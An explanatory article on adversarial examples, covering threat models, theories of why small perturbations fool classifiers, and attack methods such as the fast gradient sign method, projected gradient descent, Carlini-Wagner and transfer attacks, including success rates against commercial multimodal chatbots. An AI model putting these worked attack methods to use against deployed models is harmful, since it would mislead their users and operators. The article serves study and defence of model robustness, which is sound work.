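# Adversarial examples as a security risk: how much it matters whether anyone notices the change

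## What adversarial examples are and who might notice them

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known ones are photographs that look unaltered to a person. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, labelled correctly, and changed the pixel values very slightly. AlexNet labelled every altered picture in their figure "ostrich". The figure also shows the difference between each original and its altered version, magnified ten times so that readers can see it. The average distortion over 64 such pictures was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

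Random changes of the same size as adversarial ones have almost no effect. On images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero with designed changes of strength 0.06. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of the answers correct.

### Scores, gradients and budgets

AlexNet is a classifier, a function that takes an input (here a long list of pixel values) and returns one label from a fixed list. It scores every label and returns the one with the highest score. The loss measures how wrong those scores are, given the true label. It is close to zero when the true label has nearly all of the score and large when a wrong label does. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Developers use a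 similar gradient, taken with respect to the network's internal weights, to lower the loss in training. An attacker can leave the weights unchanged and use the gradient with respect to the image to raise the loss.

The difference between the altered input and the original is the perturbation, usually written δ. A norm measures the size of δ as a single number. The two most common norms in the literature are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size the attacker may use.

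A very common budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. An 8-bit image stores each pixel value as one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets each value move up or down by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range. A value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11. In a colour image, each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue, and the limit applies to each value. The budget doesn't limit how many pixels change, and attackers usually change nearly all of them.

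Two changes can be nearly the same size under the ℓ2 norm but very different sizes under the ℓ∞ norm. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Shifting every value by eight levels gives an ℓ2 size of 1.74, and turning one black pixel white gives 1.73. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the white dot is 32 times as large as the shift. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's (2017) history of the field, also describes attacks under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Those attacks tend to alter a few pixels a lot, so the image looks sprinkled with salt and pepper.

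A budget that makes sense for one kind of image may be far too small or too large for another. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used an ε of 0.007 on a photograph and 0.25 on handwritten digits. Their reason was that the digits are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read them after a change of that size. (Whether a small norm means a change that people cannot see is another matter, and norms turn out to be a poor guide to it.)

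With a norm in hand there are two ways to pose the attacker's problem. Szegedy and colleagues fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest δ that would produce it. Most later work fixes the budget instead and looks for the worst δ inside it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where x is the original input, y its true label and L the loss. Running such an attack on a whole test set gives the model's robust accuracy, the share of answers that stay correct under that attack. Clean accuracy is the same share on unaltered inputs.

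### From spam to ostriches

People, mostly email spammers, had been deliberately fooling classifiers for about a decade when Szegedy and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" for what they had found in deep networks. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described how spammers got past statistical filters by adding "non-spam" words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. The filter they studied, naive Bayes, adds up a score for each word and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Each word moves the total towards "spam" or "legitimate" by an amount that depends on how often the word occurred in each kind of mail during training.

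Each possible edit has a cost and lowers the total by a known amount, so the spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of edits that brings the total below the threshold. If that set costs more than a delivered message is worth, the spammer leaves the message unchanged. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows the filter's parameters, and conceded that this is unlikely in practice. In their model, the spammer stops editing when the message would no longer help to sell the product, regardless of whether the reader can see the edits.

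Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tried a cruder version at about the same time. They padded a very short advertisement for spyware-removal software with random words, making 1,000 versions at each length. With 100 common English words added, the filter SpamBayes passed 943 versions as legitimate and was unsure about the other 57. With 100 words drawn from a whole dictionary, it passed none and was unsure about 978. A second filter, CRM114, caught everything. The attack's success therefore depended on the filter and the choice of words, and anyone who opened the message would have found the 100 stray words.

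These filters were simple, and some researchers hoped that more complex, nonlinear models would resist attacks better. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 study of a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files, in which the most aggressive attack the detector's designers could think of succeeded on only 0.025% of files. But that attack suited linear models. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (a 2013 paper, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues instead followed the gradient of the detector's score, a method that works on both linear and nonlinear models.

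Biggio and colleagues tested detectors that counted about a hundred keywords in a PDF's internal structure. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing one is likely to corrupt the file. Five to ten additions almost always evaded a linear detector. An attacker who couldn't see inside the detector but had its verdicts on 100 sample files could train a substitute, attack that, and do nearly as well. Neural networks resisted the plain attack better, because their scores are so flat in places that there is no slope to follow. Biggio and colleagues overcame this by adding a term that moved each file towards the keyword counts of legitimate files.

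Szegedy and colleagues arrived at much the same technique for a different purpose. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group wanted to find out what deep networks had learned, so they searched for the smallest change that would make a network classify one object as another. They expected to see altered backgrounds or reshaped objects, but the changes they found were barely visible to people. Invisibility therefore entered the subject as a surprising finding about neural networks rather than as a requirement for attacks.

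### A narrow definition and a broad one

In the narrow sense, an adversarial example is a correctly classified input with a small change that makes the model misclassify it. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines it as an input "modified very slightly" to cause such an error, and adds that a human observer often does not notice the change. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the idea this way, with a picture of a panda and a seemingly identical picture that gets a different label.

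The broad definition drops both the original and the smallness. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) counts any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err, and Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt that wording. (Ian Goodfellow is an author on both sides of this divide, so it is not really a quarrel between camps.)

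Whether image spam counts as an adversarial example depends on the definition. In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside pictures, where word-based filters could not read it. When the filters' makers added text-recognition software, the spammers drew noise over the pictures. They built these images to fool a classifier and sent them in enormous numbers. But the narrow definition excludes the images because the spammers composed them from scratch, so there was no original image from which to measure a change δ or limit it to ε.

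The broad definition is better for security purposes because the narrow one assumes something about how attackers behave. According to Biggio and Roli, the main misconception in the area is that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. A spammer or malware author has little reason to stop at the first change that works. Biggio and colleagues point out that a defender can easily stop a file that barely evades detection by shifting the threshold slightly. The attacker does better to go as far past the threshold as circumstances allow. Biggio and Roli therefore want defenders to measure accuracy at a range of perturbation budgets and plot the curve, which also exposes a model whose accuracy is high at one chosen ε but drops sharply just above it.

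### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

A threat model is a statement of those three things. The attacker's aim can be targeted, when only one particular wrong answer will do, or untargeted, when any wrong answer will. The ostriches were targeted. For a spam filter with two possible answers the distinction disappears. (Biggio and Roli say "error-specific" and "error-generic", and keep "targeted" for attacks on particular users or inputs, which can confuse anyone who reads across the literature.)

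A white-box attacker can see inside the model and so can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. A gray-box attacker falls between the two and might know the type of model but not its weights or training data. Vassilev and colleagues use the same three levels of knowledge in their 2025 taxonomy of such attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Biggio and Roli call the black-box end "zero knowledge", but add that the attacker always has some knowledge. For example, somebody attacking an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that it learned from pictures of animals.

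What the attacker may do to the input is where threat models differ most. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five kinds of freedom:

| Kind of freedom | What the attacker must respect | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indistinguishable change | Starts from a given input; nobody can tell the result from the original | Altering a product photo when the shop's owner has the original open beside it |
| Content-preserving change | Starts from a given input; any change will do if the content survives | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
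| Unsuspicious input | Free choice of input, as long as it looks real to a person | Walking past a face-recognition camera, and the guards, in a disguise |
| Content-constrained input | Free choice of input, as long as it carries a certain content or does a certain job | Sending spam that still advertises the product |
| Unconstrained input | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone by holding something up to its camera |

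The table's rows are only roughly ordered from least to most freedom for the attacker. An indistinguishable change also preserves the content, but an unsuspicious input need not carry any particular content, and spam can look suspicious as long as it gets delivered and sells the product. The pay-per-view pirate has to show one specific match, while the spammer can rewrite the advertisement completely. Although the first row is closest to the narrow definition, Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system whose attackers would have to meet its requirement.

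Everyday words blur some of these differences. "Indistinguishable" means that a person who has both versions cannot tell which is which. "Imperceptible" is weaker, and means that a person who sees only the altered version does not notice the change. If someone crops a twentieth off the edge of a holiday photograph, the two versions are easy to tell apart side by side, but a stranger who sees only the cropped one will suspect nothing. An "unsuspicious" input only has to look ordinary, and may differ in every pixel from any existing picture.

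### Who is looking

An attacker needs the model to make a mistake, and may also have to get past monitoring software and people. The monitoring software, or detector, runs alongside the model and is meant to flag altered inputs or suspicious series of queries, such as thousands of nearly identical images from one account.

Software and people notice different changes. Biggio and Roli report a test on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, which had to recognise 28 household objects. They added a simple detector that rejected any image whose internal representation in the network lay far from those of the training images. It caught only small perturbations, although larger ones were, if anything, easier for a person to notice. The larger ones moved the image's representation in among those of the wrong object, even though the picture, of a bottle of laundry detergent for instance, still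 looked nothing like a cup.

How much visibility matters depends largely on which people are present and how they relate to the attack. Some are victims, who may be able to stop an attack if they notice it. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a scenario in which a television advertisement contains a hidden command for a voice-controlled speaker, for example to make a purchase. If the householder hears something odd and cancels the order, the attack fails. But a victim may also notice an attack and be unable to stop it, as when a harasser gets an intimate picture of someone past a website's automatic filter. The harasser needs the person in the picture to be recognisable.

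Guards have a duty to look, and in the disguise example they will stop a visitor in an obvious mask. They don't know the faces of everyone on the banned list, though, so a face that fools the camera need not resemble anyone in particular. Bystanders, such as the other website users who scroll past the harasser's picture, are neither helping nor guarding, but any of them might report it, so the attacker has to consider how quickly that could happen.

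Some people who see the attack are on the attacker's side. Viewers of a pirated boxing match, for example, want the stream to stay up. In practice, pirates crop the picture, film a television screen or put the match inside a larger background. Viewers can easily see these changes but tolerate them because they can still watch the fight.

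## Why a small change can flip a network's answer

An explanation of adversarial examples has to cover why very small changes work and why a change designed for one network often fools another, which researchers call "transfer". Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, which they split into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which differed in size, on one half, and network C, built exactly like A, on the other. They then altered test images until one of the networks got every image wrong, and gave the same altered images to the other two.

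At the smallest strength that fooled A completely, the changes raised B's error rate to 26.2% but C's only to 5.9%, compared with about 2.4% for random noise. Szegedy and colleagues then strengthened the changes to an average of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale. At that strength, changes made for A fooled B, and vice versa, on 96% to 98% of images. The rate was 22% to 50% between C and either A or B, which were trained on the other half of the data. Random noise of the same strength caused an error rate below 3%.

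Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, scattered as densely as the fractions among the real numbers. Random sampling would then almost never hit one, yet every image would have one nearby. They also calculated the most that each of AlexNet's eight layers of weights could amplify a change, and got factors between 2.75 and 11. The factors multiply to nearly 800,000, but this is an upper limit, not a measurement on real images, and they conceded that it doesn't explain transfer.

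### The linear argument

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the pockets weren't needed to explain the failure. Even the simplest classifier can fail this way if it has enough inputs.

Take a model with a single score, w·x + b, where x is the list of pixel values, w is a list of weights (one per value) and b is a constant. A positive score means one label and a negative score means the other. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ, the score moves by

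w·(x + δ) − w·x = w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

The attacker may move each value up or down by at most ε. Each term depends only on its own δᵢ, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time: add ε where the weight is positive and subtract ε where it is negative. Each term then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the largest possible movement is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of the weights, the sum of their sizes. No single term has to be large. The budget limits each value separately, so every extra input gives the attacker another small push in the same direction.

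A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and ε is 1/255, a single brightness step. Changing one value by ε then contributes 0.01/255, or about 0.00004. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the contributions add up to 150,528 × 0.01/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the contributions cancel. The sum of n terms of equal size with random signs is typically about √n times the size of one term, or 388 × 0.00004 ≈ 0.015 here. The two changes are the same size under both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 norm, but the aligned one moves the score √n ≈ 388 times as far.

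The effect of a 5.9 shift depends on what the score means. In logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, the score is the logarithm of the odds. A shift of 5.9 takes such a model from 95% confidence in one label to 95% confidence in the other, while a shift of 0.015 only moves it from 95% to about 95.07%.

The 5.9 depends on the assumed size of the weights. If they were a hundred times smaller, the aligned change would move the score by only 0.059. The ratio would stay the same, because it depends only on how evenly the weight is spread across the inputs. It equals ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is √n when all n weights are the same size and falls to 1 when a single input carries all the weight.

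Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. The aligned change, at ε = 0.25, raised the error rate to 99%. For deep networks, they replaced w with the gradient of the loss at the image in question. They pointed out that most deep networks consist largely of linear pieces, because such networks are easier to train. One step along the signs of the gradient made a deep network misread 89.4% of digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. This step became the starting point for many later attacks. When they moved an image steadily along this direction, the scores changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong labels persisted over long stretches, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets.

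The linear argument explains why designed changes succeed where random ones of equal size fail, and why linear spam filters have the same weakness as deep networks. But a deep network built from the usual units divides the space of possible images into regions, and is exactly linear only within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their altered versions lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. According to the paper, this falsifies the linear explanation.

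It rules out a strict version of the linear explanation, but not a looser one. A function can bend many times and still stay close to a straight line overall, which is enough for a single gradient step to succeed.

The argument also doesn't depend on anything the network has learned. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a gradient step finds adversarial examples even in untrained, fully connected networks with random weights. The linear argument doesn't explain why training produces weights whose sensitive directions mean nothing to a person, or why separately trained networks end up with similar sensitive directions.

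### Patterns that predict the label but that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for the answer in the training data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any number computed from an image, such as how furry it looks. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average over images x, so f tends to point towards the right label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker alters every image, within the budget, to make f as misleading as possible.

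A feature is non-robust if it helps a network classify ordinary photographs but an attacker can reverse it with a small change to the image. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns both robust and non-robust features.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and chose a wrong label, say "cat". They altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then stored it with that label. After doing this for every photograph, they trained a new network on the altered set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

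| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | Test accuracy, a reduced version of ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong label chosen at random for each | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, the same wrong label for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% right on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking, because in that training set what a person sees points consistently to the wrong answer. If every dog has the label "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats, and will score below chance. The 43.7% must come from something in the perturbations, and it must be something that also occurs in real photographs. (For the version with random labels, a check by Gabriel Goh found that visible features could account for a small part of the accuracy.)

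Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training images to keep only the patterns used by a network that had been hardened against attacks. A network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images had good accuracy both on unaltered images and under attack. Much of the brittleness therefore comes from the data rather than the training method.

On this account, calling a change "imperceptible" says as much about human perception as about the network. The network uses real evidence that people do not use, although experiments have found that such changes can slightly sway people's guesses too.

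*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* slightly overstates the case in its title. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed some that exploit no useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. The proof about random networks also suggests that useful features aren't the only cause, since an untrained network has none to exploit.

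### Ordinary errors in thousands of dimensions

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from the more familiar fact that classifiers make mistakes on noisy photographs. Suppose someone makes many copies of an image and adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.1 to every value, and a model mislabels 1% of the copies. How far from the original is the nearest image that the model mislabels?

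For a linear model the answer is exact. The mistakes fill the whole space on the far side of a flat boundary, and only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry a copy across. That part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If 1% of copies cross, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations away:

d = −σΦ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ 0.23

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. But the noise as a whole is much longer than the part that matters. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy lies about 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54 from the original in the ℓ2 norm. The nearest mistake is 24 times closer. If images had only three values, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away and the nearest mistake would be further off than that.

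Ford and colleagues used the geometry of the linear argument but tied it to a measurable error rate. For several networks, they compared the noise level that caused a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest mistake an attack could find. Most test images fell close to the linear argument's prediction.

Some did not. For one photograph of a panda, the prediction put the nearest "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. The same photograph had an "indri" (a kind of lemur) error at only 0.024.

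One theorem doesn't assume that the model is linear, but it applies only to images that are already noisy. If any model mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of an image, at least half of those copies lie within 0.23 of a mistake. To push the mistakes far away, a developer must make the model almost perfect under noise, which is difficult. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images (σ = 0.15) until it classified 99.9% of them correctly, but its accuracy was only 77.5% on noisy images it had not been trained on.

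### Features that share the same units

The most recent of the main accounts looks inside the network. Many researchers think that a network represents each property it has learned as a direction in the activity of a layer's units. A layer with 20 units has room for 20 directions at right angles to each other. It can hold many more if the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. When the next layer reads off feature j, it gets

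aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all the other features i

where aⱼ is how strongly feature j is present and vⱼ is its direction. The sum is interference from everything else that is active. In an ordinary image most features are absent, so the interference is small. An attacker can activate many features a little, each with the sign that pushes feature j the same way. This is the linear argument again, moved from the pixels to the network's internal features.

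Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that had to squeeze 100 features through 20 units and then reconstruct them. By making the features rarer in the training data, they could induce more superposition, and vulnerability rose with it. Training the toy networks on attacked inputs had the opposite effect and reduced superposition. (One arrangement, in which features sit in opposite pairs, was less vulnerable than its amount of superposition would suggest.)

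Nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure for ResNet18, an image classifier. They trained separate models to split ResNet18's activity into individual features. In the network's last stage, a strong many-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, as the theory predicts. A simpler one-step attack raised it only to 128, which fits the theory less well.

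In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) derived the best possible attack on a small synthetic network from the overlaps between its features. Attacks found by following gradients pointed in almost the same direction as the derived attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). When the researchers gave the network as many dimensions as classes, so that its features no longer had to overlap, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

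In image classifiers, how well the overlaps predicted the attacks' side effects on other classes depended on how tightly Stevinson and colleagues compressed the network. When they forced CIFAR-10's ten classes through two dimensions, the overlaps predicted the side effects well (a correlation of 0.89), but the network's accuracy on unaltered images was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. They therefore claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary. It cannot be necessary, because the model that confused 3s with 7s was vulnerable even though it has only one score, which has nothing to overlap with.

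### Which accounts explain transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that all networks trained on the same task resemble one linear classifier and therefore share its weaknesses. To test this, they made adversarial digits for a deep network and gave them to two simpler models. When the deep network and a linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The other model, which works very differently by comparing inputs with stored templates, agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of such cases. Agreement by chance would be about 11%. Shared linear behaviour probably explains much of this agreement, but it doesn't explain why different networks learn similar weights.

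An attack made for one network can also fool another, so something must align the two networks' boundaries. High-dimensional geometry alone gives no reason to expect this, because two networks can have the same error rate under noise even if their boundaries face in unrelated directions. In 3,072 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.018. If the boundaries were unrelated, a step of 0.23 straight towards one network's boundary would typically move the image only about 0.004 towards or away from the other's.

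Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained on similar photographs learn the same brittle patterns. A change that reverses a pattern for one network therefore reverses it for others. They trained five kinds of network on relabelled images made with a single ResNet-50. The kinds that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five data points are weak evidence of a correlation, but Nakkiran's result supports it. He built perturbations that do not transfer, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful. The early digit experiment is also consistent with this explanation, since transfer was much stronger between networks trained on the same half of the data.

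Stevinson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. Which features occur together in the data affects how a network arranges them, and networks with the same arrangement have the same best attacks. In their synthetic task, attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the features were independent, 33% when they came in correlated pairs and 98% when all of them were correlated. Image classifiers trained from different random starting points also developed similar overlaps between features, but the transfer rates come only from the synthetic task.

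These two accounts are compatible, since a pattern in the data can be brittle because of how the network stores it. Together they explain transfer better than the purely geometric accounts do, and both imply that transfer will continue as long as developers train on similar data.

### Larger and newer models

Larger, more recent networks are brittle too. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) tested DINOv2, a widely used vision model that other systems build on. Under a white-box attack with a budget of 3/255, its accuracy on a standard set of photographs fell from 94.89% to 0.00%. They also tested versions with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters on an image-search task. All three scored between 84 and 89 out of 100 on unaltered images and below 1.6 under every attack.

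*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models against attacks such as random noise, masks and style changes. A tenfold increase in model size cut the attacks' success by 13.4% on average, and a tenfold increase in training data cut it by 3.2%. The attacks did not include small changes designed with the model's gradient, so the improvement is weak evidence about the worst case.

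Chatbots that accept images have the same weakness as the vision models they contain. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which changes of 1/255, the budget in the worked example above, were enough to control a model's caption. It also cites a finding that neither a larger language model nor a higher image resolution helped.

Companies that sell the leading models keep the weights secret, so outsiders usually test them by transfer. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used five freely available models to design changes that would make one picture resemble another to a machine, with a budget of 16/255. They then asked other models to describe the altered picture. An attack succeeded if a judging model gave that description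 a score of at least 0.5 out of 1 for similarity to a description of the attacker's target.

The attack worked on 82.1% of images against an open model with 7 billion parameters and 82.3% against the 72-billion-parameter version. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested five recent commercial models. Its success rate ranged from 55.7% against GPT-5.6-Luna to 81.2% against Gemini-3.7-Flash, with Claude Opus 5 at 75.6%.

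The threshold matters a great deal. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports results for a similar attack on slightly older commercial models, with the bar set at 0.9. The success rates were only 3.3% to 15.0%. An attacker can therefore often get the main subject of a picture wrong, but can seldom dictate the full description. (A failed attack by this standard is not necessarily a correct answer, because the model may have described neither picture properly.)

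Some newer models seem harder to fool than their predecessors. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found small GPT-5 models harder to fool than small GPT-4.1 models. Using the same 1,000 pairs of images for each model, Jia and colleagues had a success rate of 69.6% against GPT-5.5 and between 55.7% and 61.4% against the three GPT-5.6 models. Their success rate fell from 82.2% against Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% against Opus 5, but rose from 77.6% to 81.2% between two versions of Gemini Flash.

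However, attacks may transfer less often to a newer model either because it is harder to fool or because it has less in common with the free models the attacker practised on. Distinguishing these explanations would require an attack that uses the commercial model's own gradients, which only its developer can run.

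## How attackers find the change

An attacker who has a copy of the model can work directly on the problem of finding the worst perturbation within the budget:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The gradient makes the search for a change practical, because a single calculation gives the direction to move each value. Trial and error would take too long. Even if the attacker only considers moving each value up or down by the full ε, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels allows 2 to the power of 150,528 combinations. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the true label y with the desired wrong label and lowers the loss instead of raising it.

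### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The cheapest method is the single step that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from their linear argument:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and "sign" replaces each of its entries with +1 or −1. Every pixel value therefore changes by the full budget, however small its gradient entry. The attacker then clips any value outside the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

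Goodfellow and colleagues made the field's best-known picture by applying this method to a photograph of a panda and the image classifier GoogLeNet, with ε = 0.007. That is about one brightness step of an 8-bit image on the scale GoogLeNet uses for its inputs. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* reproduces the result, in which the network classified the image as "panda" with 57.7% confidence before the change and as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after it.

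A single step is only guaranteed to be the best choice if the model is linear. In a deep network, the gradient at the original image becomes less accurate farther from that image, so a larger budget may help little. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the error rate the method caused on ImageNet stayed at around 63% to 69% for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255.

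The single-step method is much worse at producing a particular wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, picked random target labels for 1,000 photographs and tried the method at many step sizes against the classifier Inception v3. It produced the target label for only 2% of the photographs.

### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

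The obvious remedy is to take a small step, recalculate the gradient and step again. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this version, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test under the name projected gradient descent:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π moves the result back to the nearest permitted image whenever a step goes too far. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this just means clipping each value to within ε of its original and to the valid range. (The name says "descent" because the method is usually a way to lower a function. Here the attacker is climbing.)

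Three values are enough to show how it works. Take an "image" of (120, 3, 200), with ε = 8 and α = 6 brightness steps, and suppose that the loss rises by

2u − v + 0.1w(4 − u)

where u, v and w are the changes to the three values. Because of the last term, increasing the third value raises the loss only while the first has gone up by less than 4.

| | First value | Second value | Third value | Rise in loss |
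| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 120 | 3 | 200 | 0 |
| Gradient at the original | +2 | −1 | +0.4 | |
| After step 1 | 126 | −3, clipped to 0 | 206 | 13.8 |
| Gradient after step 1 | +1.4 | −1 | −0.2 | |
| After step 2 | 132, clipped to 128 | −6, clipped to 0 | 200 | 19.0 |

The second value is clipped because it reaches the bottom of the brightness scale, and the first because it would have moved 12 steps from its original when the budget allows only 8. The third value reverses direction because its gradient has changed sign. Two more small steps would lower it to 192 and bring the increase in loss to 22.2, the maximum for this function within the budget. The fast gradient sign method would have gone straight to (128, 0, 208), where the increase is only 15.8.

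How much an attacker gains by taking many small steps instead of one depends on the task. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attacks, using a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% after the single step, 50.0% after seven small steps and 45.8% after twenty. The difference was much larger for the random target labels on Inception v3, where Carlini and Wagner's many-step attack succeeded on 99% of photographs.

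An attack that follows the gradient to increase a model's loss can get stuck at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore started each search from a random point within the allowed perturbation range, and often repeated it from other points. For several images they used 100,000 starting points. The searches ended far apart, with perturbations almost at right angles to each other, but they reached very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

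### The smallest change that works: the Carlini and Wagner method

Carlini and Wagner returned to Szegedy and colleagues' version of the problem, in which the attacker looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 norm and

f(x′) = max(highest score of any other label − score of t, −κ)

With κ = 0, f is positive while some other label scores higher than t, and zero otherwise. The constant c sets the weight of changing the label relative to keeping δ small. If c is too low, the best solution is to leave the image unchanged. If c is too high, the search moves too quickly towards the new label and ends with a larger change than necessary. The attacker therefore repeats the search with several values of c, narrowing the range each time, to find the smallest that works. When comparing versions of f, Carlini and Wagner tried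 20 values of c, with 10,000 gradient steps for each.

They also avoided clipping by writing each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and searching over w.

The attack got every photograph classified under its randomly chosen target label, with an average ℓ2 change of 0.96. Spread evenly over an image's 268,203 values, that change would move each value by less than half a brightness step. The attack took 10 to 100 times as long as most earlier attacks, but no more than a few minutes per image.

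The choice of f also affected whether an attack could defeat a defence. Defensive distillation, a training method, had reduced the success of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that it made a network's raw scores roughly 80 times larger. When the network converted these scores to probabilities, the correct label's probability was so close to 1 that the computer rounded the gradient to zero, so older attacks could not tell which changes would help. The new method used the raw scores instead and succeeded every time, with changes only moderately larger than those needed without distillation.

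### Borrowing a gradient from another model

An attacker who can't see inside the target can run a white-box method on a substitute model and rely on the change also working on the target. This can take as few as one query to the target if the attacker already has a similar model, but the change is usually less effective than one made with the target's own gradient.

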